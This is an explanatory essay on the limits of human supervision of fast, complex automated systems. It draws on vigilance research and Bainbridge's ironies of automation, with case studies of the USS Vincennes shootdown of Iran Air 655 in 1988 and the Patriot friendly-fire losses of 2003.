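# Can People Supervise Fast, Complex Autonomous Systems? Evidence from Vehicles and Weapons

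## What supervising a machine involves, and why speed and complexity make it hard

Supervising an autonomous system means watching it carry out a task and stepping in if something goes wrong. Air defence crews do this, as do drivers of partly automated cars, remote staff of driverless taxi fleets, and officers who review software-generated target lists. Psychologists have studied the watching part since the Second World War. The practical question is whether a person can still do the job when the machine is very fast, hard to understand, or one of many.

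People supervising a weapon system may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. During the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the American battleship USS Missouri, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester detected it on radar. Gloucester launched two Sea Dart missiles less than 50 seconds later, a Royal Navy commander told reporters at the time, according to an Associated Press story reprinted on the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Before launching, the crew had to see the contact, judge that it was a hostile missile and choose a response. One of the Sea Darts destroyed the Silkworm 89 seconds after detection.

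Engineers and military planners describe human supervision by the person's place in the machine's cycle, or loop, of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can authorise or stop the action in time. The terms apply to single actions more than to whole machines, since a car may steer itself but need the driver's consent to change lanes.

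Whether a person is on the loop or out of it also depends on more than the system's design. Someone who is meant to be on the loop, but has only two seconds to press a stop button, is in practice out of it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, makes a similar point about training. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that the armed forces have counted little more than "a warm body" at the console as human control. Diplomats and lawyers use the phrase "meaningful" human control to exclude such arrangements, but Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that it has no agreed definition.

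In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed, instead of operating it directly. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the change from active to supervisory control in 1970, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies review of research on watching for rare events. A supervisor must notice that something needs attention, then understand what it is and whether the machine is treating it correctly. The supervisor must then decide whether to intervene and, if so, act by pressing a button, taking the wheel or calling off a missile.

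### The time budget

Each of those steps takes time, and the machine's surroundings set a limit on the total. The time budget puts two sums side by side:

time available = time from first detection to harm − time the equipment needs to respond

time needed = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Supervision can work only if the time available is at least as long as the time needed. The figures in this example do not describe any real weapon or crew. A missile that radar detects at 25 km arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. Suppose the defending missile needs 15 seconds to reach its target, and the operator needs 33 seconds: 5 to notice the contact, 15 to understand it, 10 to decide and 3 to act.

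| Detection range | Missile speed | Time to arrival | Available to the operator | Margin after 33 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 68 s | 35 s to spare |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 28 s | 13 s | 20 s short |
| 50 km | 900 m/s | 56 s | 41 s | 8 s to spare |

The operator still needs 33 seconds when the missile flies three times as fast. To restore the margin, the radar must detect the missile from further away, as in the last row, a machine must take over some of the steps, or commanders must make a decision in advance and write it into the rules. With the third option, people make the judgement before anyone knows the facts of the case.

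When a person in the loop responds too late, the system does nothing and the missile reaches the ship, whereas a system with a person on the loop goes ahead with its own action, right or wrong. If designers expect people to have too little time, their choice between these arrangements determines which error happens by default.

If a driver takes four seconds to resume control after the car signals or fails, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h) covers 120 metres in that time. If an obstacle was 150 metres away when the takeover began, 30 metres remain for braking, but the car needs about 64 metres to stop, even braking hard at 7 metres per second squared.

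If two of the slower missiles appear together and the operator must deal with them one after the other, the pair takes 66 of the 68 available seconds. A third missile would bring the total to 99. Delays also build up in less urgent work. If a remote operator's vehicles each need 30 seconds of help once every ten minutes on average, ten vehicles keep the operator busy half the time. When requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 15 seconds before the operator turns to a new one. With eighteen vehicles, the operator is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to 135 seconds, even though the operator works just as quickly and carefully.

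In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a failure that develops within a few seconds, without warning, needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until no thought is needed, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations.

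### Complexity as a separate difficulty

Extra seconds help a supervisor only if they can understand what the machine is doing. More complex behavior takes longer to understand, and sometimes a supervisor cannot understand it however much time they have.

Supervision is harder when a machine has hidden modes, settings that change what it will do without changing much of what the operator sees. The same command can then be harmless in one mode and deadly in another. In the automatic mode of the Patriot missile system, for example, readying the launchers could amount to an order to fire. No training course covers every combination of settings and every interaction between parts, because these multiply quickly as a system grows. Ten switches with two positions each allow 1,024 combinations, and a system of 50 parts contains 1,225 pairs that might affect one another.

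Automatic control can also conceal a fault. In Bainbridge's example, a controller keeps correcting for a slow drift, so the readings stay normal until the drift is too large to correct. By the time the operator takes over, the process is beyond recovery. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor their own corrections for unusual movement. Researchers call it an automation surprise when operators cannot tell what caused a problem or how to fix it. The introduction to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a May 2026 eye-tracking study, links such surprises to watching a process instead of running it, which makes people worse at predicting what the automation will do next.

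Hawley adds that targeting software tends to be brittle, meaning that it handles ordinary situations well and ambiguous ones unreliably. The operator therefore has to handle the ambiguous cases, which are the hardest and usually leave the least time.

Bainbridge thought a supervisor could not check a computer's reasoning in real time. Where the rules for a decision can be written out in full, a computer applies them faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But engineers often install the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, and then it is unclear whose view should prevail when the two differ. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The computers of 1983 followed rules that someone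 had written down. Liu and Xu point out that systems that learn from data often have no such rules, so their decisions are hard to trace at any speed.

### Watching for rare events

Noticing, the supervisor's first step, has the longest experimental record. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar observers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay were missing German submarines. The men were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of the task that Mackworth built. For two hours, an observer watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps over a white background and had to report its occasional double jumps.

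Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in the detection of rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. In later experiments reviewed by the National Academies, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. Observers also missed many signals from the start. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 per cent in one laboratory, and from around 70 to a little above 50 per cent in the other two. Detection gets worse as signals become rarer, and a well-built automatic system may fail only once in months.

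When there is little time to respond, a slow response matters as much as a missed one. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1958 experiment in which people responded more and more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, then recovered some of their speed after an interruption.

Studies of people watching several displays have had mixed results. According to the National Academies, the performance of people who monitored three displays at once declined from the first signal. But in a series of studies with 6 to 36 sources, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, perhaps because the work was more engaging. The observers still missed many signals throughout, so a person supervising several machines may stay alert and still perform poorly.

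Researchers agree that the decline occurs but disagree about its cause. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, rank it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say that explaining it remains a central problem after more than 75 years. Observers might miss more signals because they lose sensitivity, so that signals and background look more alike, because they become more cautious and report only what seems certain, or because their attention briefly lapses altogether.

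These causes are hard to separate in the data. Growing caution should reduce both correct reports and false alarms. In most vigilance tasks, though, false alarms are close to zero from the start and cannot fall much further, so caution shows up only as missed signals and looks like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which Thomson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to pick out names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, they added decoys, which were names of creatures without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to the animals and the decoys alone, the shift towards caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. A later study by other researchers found that all three causes contributed. A reanalysis of a larger data set with the same method then found lapses where a loss of sensitivity had seemed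 likely. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss them in every kind of task. The cause matters for design because a sharper display helps an observer who cannot tell signal from background but does little for one who is thinking about something else.

Researchers know more about what reduces the decline. Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention had no effect, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their performance reduced or removed the decline. In another early study, 30-second interruptions every five minutes helped markedly. People detect louder, stronger and longer signals more easily, and several hundred practice trials can make detection automatic enough to stay stable throughout a session.

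*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports the most recent large test of feedback. In a nine-minute task, 595 students saw a character flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds about once a second. They had to press a key for a zero and do nothing for a D or a backward D. All the students had a ten-second pause after each of the first four of five blocks, but only half were shown their accuracy for the block just finished. Sensitivity dropped steeply over the task in the group without feedback (an effect size of −1.43) and hardly at all in the group with it (−0.19). Since both groups had the same pauses, rest cannot explain the difference. Robison and colleagues argue that the result counts against the theory that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources, and supports the theory that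 people gradually turn their attention to other things.

The method may not transfer to a control room. The students saw a target about every seven seconds, and the experimenters knew the right answers. When an operator watches a quiet screen all night, there is nothing to score. Managers could insert false events, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Robison and colleagues also list several earlier experiments in which feedback did not help.

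### Taking over from a machine

Even a fully alert supervisor may be poorly placed to act without situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge described it before the term was common. She wrote that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and half-made decisions, which a glance at the dials could not supply. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has had no time to do this, and acts on minimum information.

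Supervisors can also lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and little overshoot, while a beginner sends it swinging above and below the target. Physical skills and knowledge of how the process behaves both fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner in an emergency. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and handling that requires more skill than normal operation.

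The argument of *Ironies of Automation* combines these points with the limits on attention. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch for rare faults, which people do badly, and take over in a crisis, which requires practice and up-to-date knowledge that operators lack because of the automation. An alarm can watch for faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

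Bainbridge's paper is short and theoretical. It draws on other people's experiments, mostly in process control and aviation, and does not estimate how large these effects are. It predicts that the more reliable the automation is, the less practice its supervisors get and the more training they need. She therefore recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator time where that is impractical. Hawley is more pessimistic. After decades of working with air defence crews, he doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for this work would be, and says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This is one experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but he warned the Army about these problems in 1992.

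### Relying too much on the machine

A supervisor can also make the wrong decision because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a watchman ignores smoke because the fire alarm is silent. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice when it is wrong, sometimes despite evidence to the contrary, as when a driver follows the navigation system onto a closed road.

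Either can happen without time pressure. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials had plenty of time to question the figures, but found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. Kahn and colleagues trace the bias to users, the design of the equipment and the organisation around it. They add that people who know a technology slightly can be more overconfident than people who don't know it at all. They recommend training standards, consistent interfaces and regular reviews of procedure, and conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error.

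Advice from a machine does not always improve detection either. In a June 2025 experiment on undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, automatic cues did not improve the performance of rested participants. With the cues, people found about 80 per cent of the threats, but they also reported threats in 72 to 80 per cent of the cases where there were none. Bainbridge cites an older study in which computer assistance made results worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's answer as well. Supervisors who check every recommendation in full save little or no time, but they add no protection unless they check some.

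### The comparison with manual operation

None of this shows that people do better without the machine. Mackworth's radar observers missed submarines while working without automation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators can be just as poor at spotting changes in readings they don't need for their own task. In some tasks, human intervention is dangerous. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the correct climb angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot should try "to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely.

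Suppose, again with invented figures, that people working by hand make 20 serious errors in a million operations. A machine makes 30, but its supervisor catches 20 of them and causes 3 more by intervening when the machine was right. The total is 13, so the supervised machine is safer than manual operation, even though the supervisor missed 10 errors. If boredom and lost skill reduce the catches to 10, the total rises to 23, and manual operation is safer. If engineers then improve the machine until it makes only 10 errors, a supervisor who catches none of them and still causes 3 makes it less safe than it would be unsupervised. An accident in which a supervisor failed therefore does not settle whether there was too much automation or too little. That requires an estimate of how people would have done by hand under the same conditions and with the same number of seconds.

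## USS Vincennes and the Iranian airliner, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. They had mistaken the airliner, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight to Dubai, for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, one of the most complex air defence systems of its time, but the captain himself turned the firing key.

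The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team questioned the crews of the ships involved, while engineers reconstructed the engagement from Vincennes's data tapes. The tapes recorded the radar's measurements second by second, along with what most operators had on their consoles and which buttons they pressed, but not the console actions of the captain and his two closest advisers.

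### What Aegis did and what people did

Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles into one system. The radar follows many aircraft and ships at once. The computers record each one's position, speed and assumed identity in a track, which has a four-digit number. The system also sends out IFF (identification friend or foe) queries, and an aircraft's transponder replies by radio with a code. All aircraft can reply in Mode III, but a reply in Mode II suggests a military aircraft. Ships in the same group share their tracks automatically over a data link.

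Aegis could automate much of the work from tracking a target to launching a missile, but people had to decide what the target was. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Fogarty report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Operators identified aircraft from IFF replies, airline timetables, altitude and behaviour. Under the task force's orders, they labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they had identified it. Only the captain or his tactical action officer could authorise a launch.

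Four large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position, course and speed, with room for a short text label. They could not show altitude, which appeared as a number on a small text display at each console once the operator had selected the track. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the number, wait, and read it again.

### Seven minutes

American warships were in the Gulf to escort tankers during the Iran–Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the USS Stark by mistake, and in April 1988 American and Iranian forces had fought in the waters where Vincennes was now operating. In late June Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. Intelligence reports warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

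On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on Vincennes's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers took his ship and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery towards the boats, and both crews opened fire at 10:13 local time. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, which was still going on when the airliner took off.

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Vincennes's radar detected it immediately, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. The airliner's transponder was sending the Mode III code that the control tower had assigned. The identification supervisor on Vincennes checked the airline timetable at his console, but the crew still classed the aircraft as an assumed enemy.

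At 10:19 the crew broadcast a first warning on the military distress frequency. About a minute later, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen. One of the ship's two guns then jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

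At 10:21, with the aircraft 28 miles away, Rogers's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander in Bahrain that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned back. The commander agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data for checking the identification. At about this time, an officer told Rogers that the contact was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers acknowledged him.

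The aircraft came within 20 miles at 10:22. Rogers held his fire because his crew had detected no radar emissions from it. He ordered them to illuminate it with a fire-control radar, which fighters can detect but airliners normally cannot. The warnings continued without a reply. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers, began to report that the aircraft was descending. Rogers also heard that it was speeding up.

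Rogers turned the key at 10:24:05. The officer at the air-warfare console had already tried several times to complete his part of the launch sequence, but had pressed the wrong buttons when prompted to select a weapon. Two missiles left the ship at 10:24:22. They hit the airliner 21 seconds later, 8 miles away at 13,500 feet.

The crew had the aircraft on radar for seven minutes before Captain Rogers turned the key to fire, but he knew of it as a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds. He was also directing a gun battle during that time. He wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his missiles were less effective at short range. At 380 knots, the aircraft covered the distance from 20 miles to 10 in about a minute and a half.

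### The recorded data and the crew's reports

The tapes from USS Vincennes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. The ship's radar, the altitude the aircraft transmitted, and witnesses from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, all support this. But several members of Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner descending.

| Distance from Vincennes | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
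|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |
| 8 nautical miles (impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

The same operator supplied the figures for 25 and 10 miles. He remembered the aircraft descending 4,200 feet over a stretch in which it climbed 4,550 feet.

These memories are poor evidence of what the crew saw before the launch. Fogarty matched one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles struck. The list of channels on the ship's voice recorder does not include the internal circuit that carried the reports of a descent, so the investigators had to rely on testimony for those reports too. But Rogers and his air-warfare adviser both testified that they heard them before the launch, and the episode is hard to explain if nobody made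 them.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Rogers authorised the shot, and his picture of events was less accurate than the system's data. Aegis might still have shot down the airliner if it had been free to fire by itself. Its sensors could not confirm that the aircraft was civilian, since a military pilot can also reply in Mode III and fly along an airline route. Programmers would also have had to give the system a rule for unidentified aircraft, and the Navy's existing rule treated those that had taken off from Iran as enemies.

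Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the issue, given how much else was uncertain and how little time Rogers had left. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, but he held fire because it was not emitting radar signals, which gives Crist's view some support.

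### Where the false picture came from

The F-14 label probably came from an IFF setting that was easy to overlook. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner's track, his equipment began listening for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The listening area stayed fixed as the aircraft flew away, and he did not move it for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals traveled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions, so he could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis's main computers, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

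The reported descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's team asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is convinced of one story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, and the tactical information coordinator believed he was watching an F-14. He feared the officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, so he spoke up at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

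The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and their theory would fit almost any mistake that made the aircraft look hostile. It also does not explain the timing. The altitudes Rogers received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, more than three minutes after the F-14 announcement. If belief in an attack distorted the coordinator's reading, it did so only in the last half-minute.

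Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out only the distance, which his listeners took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on his display. The record fits this well. When the aircraft was 12 miles away, its altitude was a little over 12,000 feet, so the distance in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were briefly the same number. The distance then kept falling. According to Crist, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly what someone would report if they mistook miles for thousands of feet. Stress would make this mistake more likely, but it could happen without an unconscious wish to see an attack.

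A change in the airliner's track number may also have misled the crew of Vincennes. The ship first listed the airliner as track 4474, while the crew of Sides listed it as 4131. Aegis merged the two records under 4131, and 4474 then passed to an American aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who later reconstructed the sequence, argued that some of the Vincennes crew kept asking for 4474 and received data on the wrong aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, considers this possible and says the system should at least have alerted operators to the change.

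The tapes partly support the theory. At 10:22 one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was travelling at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. But it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, and its number disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, by about the time the reports of a descent began. An operator reading from that track would also have given a distance of 110 miles, not 15. Fogarty's finding that no mix-up of tracks occurred does not rule out the theory, because it concerned two aircraft sharing the number 4131, not the reuse of 4474. The console data for the captain and his advisers are missing, so other mistaken selections remain possible. On the surviving evidence, the reused number could explain the false speed better than the false altitude.

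The large screens do more to explain why the mistake spread than why someone made it. The coordinator had the correct altitude on his own console. Rogers had his large screen set to show the gunboats and relied on what people told him. His air-warfare adviser had a text display in front of him and, according to Crist, could have seen at once that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser testified that he trusted the men reporting to him and had no reason to doubt them. The officers relied too much on one another and too little on the machine, so this was not automation bias as the previous section uses the term.

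The crew of Sides watched the same aircraft and came closer to identifying it correctly. One officer noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged that it posed no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. Others recalled identifying it as a civilian flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. An observer described people shouting about a commercial aircraft. None of this changed the decision on Vincennes, whose captain now had tactical command of both ships. The comparison is suggestive, but the crew of Sides were not in a gunfight and had no false Mode II reading of their own, and the aircraft was not heading towards them. They also gave their accounts after learning that it was an airliner.

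### Decisions made before the ship was built

Ding traces the crew's difficulties to the Navy's 1969 contract with the manufacturer, RCA. Matt Jaffe, an RCA systems engineer in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height, and recalls screaming at his boss about this, but the display went into service without that feature.

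According to Jaffe, RCA sent a written specification to the Navy, whose representatives came back for one meeting of a few hours. The software standard of the time made it hard to revise the specification once work had begun. Ding argues that by the time crews tried the equipment, they could no longer change its basic design. He adds that the Fogarty report has more than 70 references to Rogers and none to RCA.

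Jaffe was recalling an argument from decades earlier, but Ding also cites a report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress. Its staff finished their interviews in March 1988, before the accident could have influenced anyone's views. They found that tests of Aegis had been unrealistic because crews could work out roughly when a simulated attack would begin, what kind it would be and where it would come from. This supports the claim that nobody had properly tested the displays under combat conditions, but it does not prove that a climb indicator would have saved the airliner. Crowe did recommend that the Navy examine a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

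### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

After the shootdown, the Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its researchers watched experienced officers work through simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous contacts and little time. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues report that these officers confused similar track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and connected past events with the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned afterwards. The officers were in no danger, so crews can make mistakes like those on Vincennes without being frightened or badly trained.

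Earlier analyses had found that in 87 per cent of exchanges about what was going on, such officers compared the situation with ones they had met before, and in 12 per cent they built a new explanation. The researchers therefore designed displays to help officers recognise a pattern and notice when the situation did not fit it. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing, and a graph replayed its height and distance over time. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. The researchers used data that ships already had and left the decisions to the officers.

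Eight expert teams tested an early version in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, in varied order so that practice would not favour either. With the prototype, the teams had significantly fewer conversations to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new displays 66 per cent of the time.

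The experiment was small, and Morrison and colleagues could not measure the effect of each display separately, so the effect of the climb arrow alone is unknown. Acting more often against real threats is also different from sparing harmless aircraft. Still, the same officers did better when the same data was displayed more clearly, which is good evidence that the 1988 display was part of the problem. A later paper from the programme, Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out plans to study better displays and better training together.

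### Responsibility and the settlement

The first American account repeated the crew's mistakes. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and outside its normal air corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points. The airliner was about 3 nautical miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide.

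Fogarty nevertheless found no negligence by Navy personnel and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, but he criticised how Rogers had arranged his team. Rogers had seated his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him, but that officer also had to handle radio traffic with the task force. The console that normally coordinated air defence went to someone who had not completed the formal qualification for it. This arrangement weakened the independent check that might have caught the false altitude. Crist censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered him to withdraw the censure, according to a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense report.

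Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *iran air flight 655*, Iran's government holds that the United States shot the aircraft down recklessly and in violation of international law, after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. The two governments therefore also disagree about the events that led up to the final minutes. If Vincennes should not have been chasing gunboats in Iranian waters, Rogers helped create the pressure he was under.

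They also disagree about the warnings. The Iran Chamber Society, in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* cites the International Civil Aviation Organization as finding that the Americans used the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent Iranian fighter. Fogarty's timeline supports this for five of the nine warnings, which were sent on a military frequency that the Navy did not expect airliners to answer. The other four, sent on the civilian distress frequency, gave a course and speed but did not clearly identify the airliner. Fogarty thought that its pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to be listening. Vincennes's crew could not easily join that conversation because American ships in the Gulf had a single radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour.

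President Ronald Reagan expressed deep regret in a diplomatic note. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, or $213,103.45 for each person killed. According to The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, it did so without admitting legal liability or formally apologising.

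## The Patriot missile system and two allied aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft on their own side. They killed the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The crews acted on what their equipment showed them, which wrongly identified both aircraft as missiles, whereas the officers on Vincennes had acted on spoken reports that differed from their ship's data.

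A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run engagements. It normally reports to a battalion command post, which oversees several batteries.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer identifies and ranks threats but cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever meets its criteria for a threat unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile after launch.

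A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic was adapted from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's crew gave permission to begin, the computer controlled the battle. Safeguard was designed to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley complains that the Army never thought through this difference. The Army also kept Safeguard's all-or-nothing design, which gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had started.

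When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. From 1988, engineers upgraded the system to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official Army guidance made automatic mode the default.

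### The Tornado

Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The system had no general air defence role, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just started to descend, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired, as their rules allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises this account, which comes from the RAF's board of inquiry.

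The inquiry found that Patriot showed the wrong symbol because its software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available around the world instead of the few that Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent met the criteria. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

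Other precautions failed too. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

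In FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, a Patriot battery commander explained that crews could not engage an unknown aircraft in a safe corridor, even if its IFF had failed. That rule protects only objects that the computer has classified as aircraft, so it did not cover the Tornado once Patriot had labelled the plane a missile.

The British inquiry put the time to decide at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its crews, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two sources may have counted from different moments. In ten seconds the crew could not have asked the neighbouring battery about the track, which they might have had time to do in a minute.

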